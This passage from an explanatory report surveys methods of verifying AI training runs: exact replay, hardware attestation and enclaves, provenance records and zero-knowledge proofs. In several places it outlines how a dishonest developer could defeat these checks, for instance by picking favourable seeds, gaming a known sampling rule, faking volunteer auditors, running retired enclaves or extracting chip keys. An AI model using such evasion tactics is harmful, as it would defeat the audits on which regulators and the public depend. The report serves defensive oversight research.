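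RepOps deals with each source of disagreement by imposing one convention on every chip, generally one that the least capable chip can follow. It fixes the order of addition and always rounds a × b + c twice, once after the multiplication and once after the addition. Because Apple's GPUs can't keep subnormal numbers, RepOps sets them to zero on every chip. Its random-number generator computes the value at position i directly from the seed and i, so the result doesn't depend on how a GPU divides up the work.

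The data follows a single fixed stream. Random generators that depend only on the seed and the list of data files determine which source supplies the next document and the order of the documents. The program joins the documents end to end, cuts the result into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, and only then assigns the windows to GPUs. With 48 GPUs, window 53 goes to GPU 5 (counting from 0), and with a single device it goes to that device, but its text is the same either way.

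Gensyn chose 42 as its seed, which is harmless in a demonstration. But a developer with something to gain could try many seeds and keep the one whose data order suits them best.

To replay one step of the cluster, the auditor's device takes the part of each GPU in turn. In the main phase of training, it works through six small batches for GPU 0, adds up their gradients, does the same for GPU 1, and so on up to GPU 47. The cluster consists of six servers with eight GPUs each, and the device has to reproduce the cluster's grouping as well. It adds the gradients within a server in a fixed order. If g₁ to g₆ are the averages for the six servers, it then combines them as

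((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

and updates the weights. It never has to hold all 48 gradients at once, which is why a single machine has enough memory.

The auditor compares the result with a published hash. Gensyn recorded a hash for every step, covering the data batches, the weights, the gradients and the training algorithm's running averages. Even if an undeclared document left the rounded weights unchanged, the hash of the batch would reveal it.

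Time is a bigger constraint than memory. Judging by the speed of Gensyn's code on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and almost two and a half years for the whole run. Gensyn proposes sharing the audit among volunteers who each certify some of the steps. It published full checkpoints only every 100 steps, so checking step 5,050 means starting from step 5,000. Each stretch of 100 steps would take an H100 about a day, or two days near the end of the run, where the batches are twice as large. Around 810 volunteers with one H100 each could therefore check the whole run in a couple of days.

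This seems achievable, but *OPEN-1B* reports no outside audit, and it isn't clear how much of the run anyone except Gensyn has replayed. The evidence so far comes from Gensyn's restarts. Engineering problems interrupted the run six times, and each time Gensyn went back to an earlier checkpoint and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the originals. This is a useful test of repeatability on the same cluster, but it provides little evidence about other hardware. Gensyn also has a commercial interest in showing that results can be reproduced exactly. In Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*, Gensyn describes a business that uses AI to settle bets on prediction markets, with receipts that let anyone re-run a decision and get identical bits.

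A shared audit also has to deal with fake volunteers. A dishonest developer could certify its own false step under another name, so the value of a list of certificates depends on how independent the people who issued them are. False accusations are much less of a worry, because anyone can check them by replaying the disputed step.

### What exactness cost Gensyn

Open-1B trained at about a fifth of the normal speed. Standard PyTorch processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as Gensyn's code on six servers, and 6.8 times as many on one server. The gap was smaller on six servers mainly because the network between them was slow, which slowed PyTorch more than Gensyn's code. With a faster network, the gap would probably be closer to the single-server figure.

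These comparisons leave out the hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing included, PyTorch was about 6.7 times as fast on six servers. Gensyn ran the hashing on the servers' CPUs and expects that moving it to the GPUs will remove nearly all of this delay.

The comparison also makes exact arithmetic look better than it should, because Gensyn switched to a faster number format. PyTorch used bf16, a 16-bit floating-point format that is common in training. Gensyn did most of its matrix multiplications in int8, which uses 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the GPU can add them in any order and get the same result, which lets it use its fastest circuits. When Gensyn ran its own code in bf16 on one server, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast.

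Gensyn also trained the same architecture on the same data in ordinary bf16, and its final loss was about 0.2 nats lower than the int8 model's. This means the bf16 model gave the correct next token about 1.2 times the probability that the int8 model did, on average. The difference combines the effects of the number format and the reproducible code, so it doesn't show how exactness alone affects a model's quality.

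Slow training limited how much Gensyn could train Open-1B. OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, was trained on ten times as much text and averages 31.9 on a set of standard benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B. A developer who wants a competitive model would find that gap hard to accept.

### Replay on matching hardware

Most of this overhead comes from requiring different kinds of chips to produce identical results. *ReplayAudit* drops that requirement. Its auditor uses the same type of GPU and the same software versions as the provider, and both turn on deterministic settings. Its tests involved fine-tuning existing models with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

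The auditor replayed 2,100 steps on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, and every step matched bit for bit. For the 7-billion-weight model, training took 13.4% longer with texts of 512 tokens and 49.9% longer with texts of 2,048 tokens. Nearly all of the extra time came from the deterministic settings. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%.

The researchers also planted three faults in a 100-step run: a false loss figure, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a step that skipped its update. An auditor who drew ten steps at random caught the false report of movement. The provider had claimed that the weights did not move, while the replay gave a movement of 0.085. The audit stopped there, after 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for training. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

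*ReplayAudit* reports no false alarms in 15,000 clean checks, but those checks were simulated. There is less evidence from real replays. All 29 complete audits passed, but they all examined the same honest run. Exact replay should in principle produce no false alarms, so these results are what we would expect if the software works.

In the full design, the auditor waits until the provider has sealed its records, then chooses which steps to recompute using a random number that neither side can influence. The number comes from drand, a public service that publishes a new one at regular intervals. The test on the model with 7 billion weights instead used random numbers from the auditor's own machine, and the researchers tried drand only on a 20-step toy example.

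They also tried checking more of the steps where the reported loss or movement looked unusual. When the fault was a learning rate four times too high, this cut audit time by 49% or 67% compared with random checking, depending on how many steps were affected. It took 38% longer than random checking when the fault was a skipped update, because the skipped steps didn't stand out. These figures assume that the auditor knows the type of fault when deciding how many steps to check. A forger who knows the selection rule can report ordinary-looking numbers, so an auditor should probably keep a good share of the checks random.

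### Batch size and reinforcement learning

Identical hardware and software can still give different answers when the batch size changes. A chatbot service collects questions from several users and runs them through the model together. With three questions in the batch, the GPU may split each sum into many pieces to keep all its cores busy. With 300, the cores already have enough work, so it may leave the sums whole. The last digits of the numbers behind one user's answer therefore depend on how many other people were asking questions at the time. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, those digits can determine which word comes out, and the rest of the answer depends on that word.

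A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU. Batch-invariant kernels split the sums the same way whatever the batch size, which makes them slower.

In ordinary training the recipe fixes the batch size, so this hardly matters. Reinforcement learning is harder because the model produces its own training data. It attempts a set of problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes the successful ones more likely. Developers often generate the attempts with serving software and compute the update with separate training software, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for each word. An error of 0.1% per word, always in the same direction, would change the probability of a 1,000-word answer by a factor of 2.7. The update would then treat the answer as though a different model had written it, which can make training unstable. Developers therefore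 have reason to want identical bits even if no one audits them.

An auditor can replay the update without regenerating anything if the prover saved the attempts and scores and committed to them like any other data. But this doesn't show that the model wrote those attempts, and a dishonest prover could write some of them by hand. To rule that out, the auditor has to regenerate a sample from the recorded weights and seed. This needs batch-invariant kernels and a record of which version of the weights produced each attempt. If the model used a live web search, the auditor has to use the saved search results.

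Generating text deterministically is fairly well understood. Hatta points to research by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab and by the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving system. DeepSeek's software for running its V4 model is also reportedly both deterministic and batch-invariant. Replaying an entire reinforcement-learning run exactly is a much bigger step. Neither Open-1B, which was only pretrained, nor the tests of *ReplayAudit*, which used ordinary fine-tuning, involved reinforcement learning.

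### Can a developer freeze its whole software stack?

Many engineers would say that exact replay is impractical outside a demonstration. A single nondeterministic component breaks it, whether that component is in the framework, the mathematical libraries, the communication between machines, the compiler, a custom kernel or the data pipeline. Some of the code belongs to chip makers who don't publish it, and any update can change the order of an addition without notice. A developer would have to freeze all of this software or keep testing it. That burden falls on honest and dishonest developers alike, which gives both a reason to move their work to computers that nobody monitors.

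Gensyn's experience supports some of this. Its int8 attention code once produced zero gradients for part of the model, and the fix had to work identically on every kind of chip. Gensyn also avoided stochastic rounding, a standard remedy for instability at low precision, because the usual version draws random numbers that an auditor couldn't reproduce.

The software versions need to stay fixed only for the length of one run, and the next run can use newer ones. The developer can save each run's versions as a single file and commit to its hash. Deterministic training on fixed hardware is also less unusual than the objection implies. Hatta cites earlier research that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model, and a view from the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, that people overstate how unpredictable machine learning is. According to PyTorch's own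 guidance, training is repeatable on a given platform and version if the user chooses the right settings, but this isn't guaranteed across different platforms.

The costs depend heavily on how much of the hardware and software the auditor has to match:

| System | Hardware on which the replay matched or should match | Largest training test | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | Fine-tuning, 117 million weights | 20–40% more time, 18–20 MB of log per step |
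| Arun and colleagues | Different GPUs with standard 32-bit arithmetic | Fine-tuning, 8 billion weights, one GPU | 126% more time |
| *OPEN-1B* | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | Pretraining, 1.6 billion weights, 48 GPUs | 5.2 times as long, before hashing |
| *ReplayAudit* | Same GPU type and software | Fine-tuning, 14 billion weights | 13–50% more time (at 7 billion weights) |

An extra 13% to 50% on a $10,000 fine-tuning job is affordable if the customer has any serious reason to distrust the provider. A fivefold slowdown on a $100 million pretraining run would add $400 million, which no developer is likely to pay voluntarily. Replay on matching hardware would be far cheaper if the fine-tuning percentages also held for pretraining, but nobody has shown that they do for thousands of GPUs. The auditor would also need a supply of the same chips, and a flaw built into that type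 of chip would affect the original run and the replay equally.

Gensyn slows the training run so that other machines can reproduce it. An auditor might avoid this slowdown by imitating the fast order of operations that the trainer's GPU already uses. *ReplayAudit* mentions a 2026 system called Hawkeye that does this for matrix multiplication, reproducing the results of NVIDIA GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor. If researchers can extend this to a complete training step, the auditor will do most of the extra computation, and only for the small part of the run being repeated.

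## Letting the hardware attest to what it ran

With attestation, the developer trains on a machine whose hardware records which software it loaded and signs the record with a key that the developer can't extract. Anyone with the hardware maker's public certificate can then check the signature on a laptop. Unlike both kinds of replay, attestation doesn't require spare chips or an auditor whom the developer trusts with its data and weights.

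Attestation also covers the code behind every training step, because the machine records the program before starting it, whereas sampled replay can miss a backdoor planted in a few steps. Attestation doesn't depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, so the developer can keep its fast, nondeterministic software, and the check needs no allowance for rounding differences that a forger could exploit.

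Hardware protection adds little overhead compared with exact replay. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with and without protection on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Protection slowed training by 10% to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. By comparison, Open-1B's exact arithmetic made training more than five times slower. Protection slowed answers to users' questions by about 1% to 3% with well-chosen settings and 30% to 40% with standard ones. Both researchers work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, and they tested only one server, so the training figure may not hold for a cluster.

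Developers can also keep their secrets. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) point out in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that AI companies heavily restrict outsiders' access to a model's internals. They write for Tinfoil, which rents out protected machines. Tinfoil says the organisation Pour Demain used these machines to test the internals of a model with 744 billion weights without ever seeing the weights.

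### From power-on to a signed quote

Most servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with a few registers that software can't set directly. Software can only extend a register, which means mixing a new measurement into the value already there:

new value = H(old value ∘ measurement)

In measured boot, each piece of software hashes the next one before starting it and extends a register with that hash, called a measurement. Extending the register replaces its value R with H(R ∘ m), where H is a hash function, ∘ joins two strings, and m is the measurement. Suppose the register starts at 0. A small piece of fixed code hashes the firmware to get f and extends the register to R₁ = H(0 ∘ f). Before starting the bootloader, the firmware hashes it to get b and extends the register to R₂ = H(R₁ ∘ b). The bootloader does the same for the operating system, and the operating system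 for the training program.

A tampered bootloader could extend the register with false hashes for everything loaded after it. But the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's hash, so R₂ is wrong. To repair the register, the bootloader would need a measurement that turns the wrong value into the right one, and nobody knows a practical way to find one. Restarting the machine clears the register, but the firmware then measures the bootloader again.

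The verifier checks the result as follows:

1. Send the machine a fresh random number, called a challenge.
2. Receive a quote, which is the register value and the challenge, signed with a private key held inside the chip.
3. Check the maker's certificate for that key, to rule out a program imitating a chip.
4. Check that the quote contains the right challenge, to rule out an old quote from a time when the machine was honest.
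5. Compare the register with the value that the approved software should produce.

A keyserver releases the keys that decrypt the data or weights only after this check, so an altered program cannot decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design in which the quote also contains a public key that the protected program has just generated. The keyserver uses that public key to encrypt its reply, so only that program can read the decryption key inside.

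This protects a developer from its cloud provider. It does less for a regulator checking the developer, because the developer may hold another copy of the data and weights and can use it on any machine. The regulator therefore has to insist on a quote that covers the delivered model.

The verifier also needs to know what value the register should hold. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the program's source code to everyone involved and having several parties compile it. If their builds match bit for bit, they can all calculate the expected value without trusting whoever built the copy in use.

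### Protecting the program while it runs

Measured boot shows what a machine loaded, but the machine's owner could still change the program's memory afterward. A trusted execution environment, also called an enclave, prevents this by isolating the program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system the owner controls. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that confidential virtual machines have since removed most of this burden, because they run ordinary applications. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys the host never has, and measures the virtual machine before it starts.

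GPUs are separate devices, so they need their own protection. In the system Asad and Grunseid tested, each GPU starts in a confidential mode and produces a signed report on itself. It releases the keys for its encrypted link to the virtual machine only after the attestation checks succeed. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the GPUs and disables the tools engineers use to find slow code, because those tools could leak protected memory. Losing them is inconvenient during training.

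Not every AI chip supports this. A developer can instead attach an ordinary accelerator to the processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this isn't fully secure because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

### A certificate for a training run

None of this connects a program to the model it produced. In 2024 the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security built AICert, a demonstration that does. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes it.

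Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 10,000 public medical questions. In simplified form, the machine boots and its register reaches a value R that reflects the firmware, operating system and training software. The software then hashes the configuration file to get c and the dataset to get d, and extends the register with both. After training, it hashes the final weights to get w and extends the register once more:

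final value = H(H(H(R ∘ c) ∘ d) ∘ w)

The TPM signs this value, binding all the ingredients into one certificate. A verifier with the configuration, the data and the weights can hash each one and recalculate the final value. It won't match the signed value if the company added even one undeclared question, which changes the data hash d, or trained honestly and then altered the weights, which changes the weights hash w.

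Aguirre and Millet also claim that the verifier can confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. This doesn't follow, since the declared questions might contain the backdoor, and they acknowledge that the project hasn't addressed poisoned data. AICert worked only for fine-tuning on public data in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it. It used a virtual TPM, which is software that imitates the chip, so the verifier would also have to trust the cloud provider.

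A more recent system, *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), runs the whole job inside an enclave, combining an Intel confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. For a training run, the enclave signs the verifier's challenge together with hashes of the dataset, model architecture, settings, tokenizer and final weights, and includes the GPU's own report.

The dataset is the hardest part to attest to because it may be too large for protected memory, in which case it stays on a disk that the prover controls. The prover could then give the enclave one dataset to hash and another to train on. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the training program reads it. But training reads records in random order, and an ordinary chain of hashes would give a different result for every order.

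PAL\*M turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. With the prime 11 and records that become 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105 and the remainder is 6, whatever the order. If the prover swaps the second record for one that becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. PAL\*M uses a 2,048-bit prime, so finding a different dataset with the same remainder isn't practical. It also hashes each record together with its position in the dataset, which stops the disk from supplying record 12 when the program requests record 40.

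Training the 124-million-weight GPT-2 this way took 425 minutes instead of 401. Fine-tuning three models with 4 to 8 billion weights took at most about 2% longer. The comparison runs also used a confidential virtual machine, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the virtual machine itself. Hashing slows a job proportionally more when each record needs little other processing. Calculating simple statistics for the full dataset took 9.6 hours instead of 5.5, although a developer has to do that only once per dataset.

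That calculation is useful because the enclave can sign the statistics without revealing the data. A developer could in principle run an agreed filter over a secret dataset and give a regulator the signed result. The regulator would have to trust the filter, but could inspect its code. Certificates can also form a chain, in which the output hash of a preprocessing step is the input hash of a training run.

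All of this happened on a single GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine in a cluster could certify its share of the data, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work. A verifier would need to know that thousands of attestation quotes belong to the same run, and that no unattested machine contributed a gradient. Attested training at the scale of a frontier model is therefore still a proposal. Smaller-scale attested training is reaching customers. Tinfoil (2026) reports that Workshop Labs is building a service on Tinfoil's machines that fine-tunes open models on customers' private data.

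### What AI companies have published

Anthropic and Google have both published designs, but for serving models rather than training them. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), from Anthropic's work with the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a small trusted program called the loader. On the servers that run the model, only the loader can decrypt the weights and users' requests. Before a request reaches these servers, a separate server decrypts it, prepares it for the model, and encrypts it again. Most of the software on the model's servers runs outside the loader and can change every week without affecting security. The loader accepts only code signed by Anthropic's build system, and signing requires a review by several engineers.

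Anthropic called this "just a sketch" and relied on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines. It was also exploring keyservers run by other parties, which would matter more to an outside verifier than anything else in the design. The joint paper with Pattern Labs mentions confidential training only as an option for the most dangerous models. If a company trained such a model inside an enclave from the start, even its own staff would have no direct access to the weights. That would hinder the insiders whom Banerjee and Aarne worry about, but the joint paper doesn't give a design for this kind of training.

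Google uses hardware attestation when its Gemini models process personal data from phones, as *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains. Google's Titan security chip anchors the attestation, and a server receives its secret key only if its measurements match reference values. Phones communicate only with servers that hold such a key. Before a program handles any traffic, Google publishes the program's hash in a public ledger, so the company can't quietly deny having used that version.

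The weakness is that Google keeps the reference values and checks them itself. It also designs the AI chips and runs the data centres. An outside auditor had reviewed the design by the time of release, but Google was still only planning to let experts inspect the attestation evidence in later versions. This arrangement may be enough for someone who trusts Google and worries about a rogue employee, but it wouldn't satisfy a regulator who wanted to check Google.

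Other companies have split these roles. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a system in which a separate Intel service appraises the evidence, although Intel may also have made the processor. Tinfoil has the customer's own software compare the measurements with a public log. An outside verifier should probably prefer this arrangement, since it removes the operator from the decision.

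### What the verifier still has to trust

Attestation removes the prover's operating system from the trusted base and puts several other things in:

- **The maker's keys.** Anyone who obtains the keys behind a chip maker's certificates can sign quotes for a machine that doesn't exist. A government could also order a maker to hand them over, which makes a treaty between rival states hard to build on one country's chips.
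- **The hardware and its firmware.** A flaw in either can break the isolation, and so can corruption in the making of the chip.
- **The list of approved programs.** An old version with a known flaw still produces a valid quote. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attackers deliberately running a retired enclave for this reason, so the verifier has to strike old versions off the list.
- **The measured program, and everything it loads.** This includes the operating system inside the enclave and libraries such as PyTorch, which together are far too long for anyone to read.

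The last of these is the most serious for checking how a developer made a model. A quote can accurately record a malicious program, just as a truthful transcript can describe training on poisoned text. Attestation gives a regulator a reliable account of what to inspect, but someone still has to inspect it.

A trustworthy program can also be compromised after the machine has measured it. The system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), for example, hashes the weights once at startup and reuses that hash for every answer. If an attacker uses a library bug to replace the weights in memory, later quotes will still look right. The same could happen halfway through a training run.

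*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called EVOLVE, which rewrites the program so that nearly every write to memory passes through a small monitor inside the enclave. If code that doesn't belong to the requested operation tries to change the output, the monitor changes a flag from 1 to 0, and the signed report includes that flag. With EVOLVE, requests took on average 1.07 times as long for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for simple neural networks. Both are far simpler than a language model, and doubling the time a large training run takes would remove much of attestation's advantage over replay.

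### Physical attacks and the case for guards

In 2025, researchers with physical access to the memory bus, which connects a processor to its memory, defeated protections of this kind. The makers reply that they never promised protection against such attacks. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope, according to *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an article from the IT company noze. PAL\*M and EVOLVE also exclude physical attacks.

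This is a fair reply to the usual customer, who rents a server from a cloud provider that already guards its buildings and has little to gain from tampering with one customer's machine. But when the developer being checked owns the data centre, the party with a reason to cheat also controls physical access to the machines. It can take as long as it likes to attack them, and if it extracts a signing key from one processor, it could sign false quotes for training that happened somewhere else.

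So the building needs guards who answer to someone other than the developer. Inspectors could seal the racks and record who opens them, or the developer could train in a data centre run by a company with no stake in the model. The verifier should also register each chip's key at installation and reject attestation quotes from any other chip, so that a key stolen from an unguarded machine is useless. These are ordinary measures and would probably cost much less than making a large training run exactly reproducible.

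Better hardware would help. A RAND report, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, calls for enclaves with protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels, which are meant for models that states might try to steal. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists custom motherboards among its defences against physical attack, but Google designed those boards to protect its servers from other people.

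### Signatures, provenance and bills of materials

Companies already attach several simpler records to models. The most basic is a signature. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with its private key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* proposes signing and encrypting weights before publication and decrypting them only in an attested environment. This protects the weights in transit, but the signature shows only who vouches for the file and doesn't show how they made it.

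Provenance standards cover more of the history. SLSA, for example, is an industry framework for recording how a build system turned source code into a program. Google compares to SLSA its internal rule that servers may run only authorised code. But a record from a legitimate build system doesn't help if an attacker controls that system, as with the poisoned LiteLLM release.

An AI bill of materials is a document that lists what went into a model, including its data, training procedure and cost. The US Army asked companies for information about them in November 2023. The developer usually writes the document, and nobody else can tell what it omits. Aguirre and Millet argue that a buyer can't check one by retraining the model, because the weights would come out different. Open-1B has since shown that exact retraining is possible, but it has drawbacks that few developers will accept, so buyers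 still can't check most models this way.

| Record | Who or what produces it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The publisher | Who vouches for the file, and that it hasn't changed since | The publisher signs a model with a backdoor |
| Provenance statement | The build or training system | Which system made the file, and from which declared inputs | An intruder controls the system |
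| AI bill of materials | Usually the developer | What the developer claims to have used | The developer leaves something out |
| Attested certificate | Hardware and a measured program | Which program ran, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs | The program or data is malicious, or someone has broken the hardware |

These records work better together. AICert's output is a bill of materials in which the hashes come from a measured program instead of from the developer. An undeclared dataset can't enter that run without changing the certificate. But the developer can still train a second model on an unattested machine, leave it out of the records, and deploy it under the first model's name.

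## Proving the training mathematically

A cryptographic proof would let the verifier stop relying on the chip maker and the guards. After training, the developer computes the proof, a file showing that the final weights follow from the committed data, starting weights and training procedure. A developer who skipped a step or used a different learning rate has practically no chance of producing a file that passes the check. This holds even if all the developer's software is malicious and all its chips are faulty, because the verifier relies only on the mathematics and its own checking program.

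A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about the data or weights except that the claim is true, whereas an auditor who replays training usually has to see both. Proofs can also cover every training step, so they could catch a single false step in 100,000, which an auditor checking a small random sample would almost certainly miss.

Rival states would probably benefit most. Each could check the same proof file on its own computers, with a program its own experts had written, without trusting the other side's hardware or learning its secrets. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives public checking and independence from hardware makers as reasons to study proofs, although most of the review is about their cost.

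### Proving one update

Suppose a model has a single weight, w = 3, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. For a training example with x = 2 and y = 10, it predicts 6, so the error is −4. Multiplying the error by x gives a gradient of −8, and with a learning rate of 1/4 the new weight w′ is 5.

The prover first commits to the example, the old weight and the new weight. It then writes the update as equations, where e is the error and g is the gradient:

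e = w·x − y

g = e·x

4·w′ = 4·w − g

The last equation is multiplied by 4 so that it contains only whole numbers. Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 96, where counting starts again at 0 after 96. In this field, −4 becomes 93 and −8 becomes 89, and all three equations still hold. If the prover had kept the old weight, the two sides of the last equation would be 12 and 20. The example field has 97 elements, while one version of *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses a field whose number of elements is 77 digits long.

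A real update involves too many equations to check one at a time. Most of them come from matrix multiplications, where each entry of the result is a long sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets the verifier check such a sum without adding it up. In each round, the prover sends a short polynomial that summarises the sum, and the verifier replies with a random number. Each round halves the number of terms in the claim, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier compares a single value with the prover's commitment.

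The verifier catches a cheating prover by picking numbers at random. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 97 numbers in the small field. In the large field, the verifier has almost no chance of picking a number where the lines match. If it picks any other number, the prover has to defend another false claim, and the last false claim contradicts the commitment. More complicated polynomials can match at more points, but still only at very few.

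Exponentials and similar functions are hard to write as additions and multiplications, so the prover instead shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used sumchecks and tables to prove the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The prover can also replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own messages, which turns the conversation into a file that anyone can check later.

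The proofs of the individual steps must then be combined into one. Each step's proof includes hashes of the weights before and after the step, so that the hash after one step can be matched to the hash before the next. In Kaizen, a system from 2024, each new proof covers both the current step and the validity of the previous proof, as *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains. A valid final proof therefore covers the whole run.

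### Why rounding is awkward

Computers usually round the result of a multiplication, and rounding is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Suppose a system keeps one decimal place and stores 1.3 and 1.2 as the whole numbers 13 and 12. Their product is 156, which the system has to divide by 10 and round to 16, meaning 1.6. The prover can show this with the equation

13 × 12 = 10 × 16 − 4

and a separate proof that the remainder, −4, lies between −5 and 4. Without the second proof, it could claim that the answer was 90 and supply a remainder of −744. So if whoever writes the equations forgets one such range check, a false claim can have a valid proof.

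Floating-point numbers are harder still, because the amount of rounding depends on the size of the number. Rounding also breaks the algebra that makes proofs fast. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.2 gives 1.6, and adding that to itself gives 3.2. But 1.3 × (1.2 + 1.2) gives 3.1. The computer rounds correctly at every step, but a check that expects the two answers to be equal would reject an honest prover.

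Most systems therefore prove a version of training that uses whole numbers with a fixed scale, as in the example with 13 and 12. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, this arithmetic and some approximated functions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by only 2% to 3%. The system also accepts values within set error limits, which a dishonest prover could in principle exploit, as a forger can exploit the tolerance in approximate replay.

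### From image classifiers to language models

Early proofs of training covered logistic regression, a simple statistical method. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) extended them to neural networks. Its system took tens of seconds to prove the forward and backward passes of a network with 10 million weights, according to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025).

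Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) reports that this was 24 times as fast as general-purpose methods for chaining proofs, and that the final proof doesn't grow with the number of steps. At 15 minutes per step, proving a run with as many steps as Open-1B's would take more than two years.

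Liao and colleagues produced proofs of LoRA fine-tuning for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Each training step took two to four minutes to prove on one data-centre GPU, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues tested the system, checking a proof took 14% to 31% as long as producing it, so checking isn't always as quick as advocates of proofs suggest.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports much better figures. Proving a LoRA step on a server with two to four GPUs took 17 or 31 seconds, depending on the size of the add-on. Combining 10,000 of these proofs took nine minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop could check the final proof in about 0.2 seconds. At 17 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take almost two days, which might be acceptable for a medical or financial model. But Xia and colleagues list the size of the underlying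 model as unreported, so it's hard to tell how much of an improvement this is.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of proving its training history. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to do well on that text. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of training, but the proof gives no information about how the developer made the model. Someone who stole the weights could pass, and so could a developer whose model has a backdoor that the auditor's text doesn't trigger.

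| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Proof size and checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Full training | VGG-11 image classifier | 15 minutes per step | Neither grows with the number of steps |
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3–13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step | Checking takes 14–31% as long as proving |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | A whole LoRA run | Size not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | 4–6 MB for the whole run, under 0.2 seconds |
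| Liang and colleagues | Performance on 512 tokens | 1.1–13 billion weights | 41–131 seconds, main operations only | Under 0.5 seconds |

None of these systems has proved the pretraining of a large language model.

### The cost, and proofs on demand

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports an estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much computing as the training. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Much of the overhead arises because GPUs are fastest with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that this takes 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total for one LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights. The job fits on one GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

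Advocates reply that the developer doesn't have to prove every step. It can commit to the whole run, and the auditor can then demand proofs for a few steps chosen at random. This makes proofs practical only if the compute needed to prove each step also falls a long way. Suppose the auditor picks 300 steps from a run of 100,000. If proving a step takes 1,000 times as much compute as running it, the 300 proofs take three times as much as the entire run. If proving a step takes 500,000 times as much, they take 1,500 times as much as the run.

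Sampling also removes the main advantage of proofs over replay, because the auditor would again miss most backdoors planted in a handful of steps. Replaying the same 300 steps would cost about 0.3% as much as the training run, so sampled proofs are probably worth the extra money only when the developer can't let any auditor see its data or weights.

### A design for frontier training

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed sampling within each step as well. Their design covers the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It works as follows:

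1. The developer publishes a hash that commits it to a specification of the training step, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification itself stays secret.
2. The auditor picks documents at random from the committed dataset, and the developer proves one full training step on them.
3. During the run, the GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, while devices on the network hash the traffic between servers.
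4. The auditor signs the record so that nobody can change it, then chooses which operations to check.
5. The developer reruns those operations and proves that a random sample of the resulting numbers matches both the specification and the recorded hashes.

The network hashes are necessary because the developer supplies all the other records and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. But using the hashes means the auditor must trust hardware again, namely the network devices.

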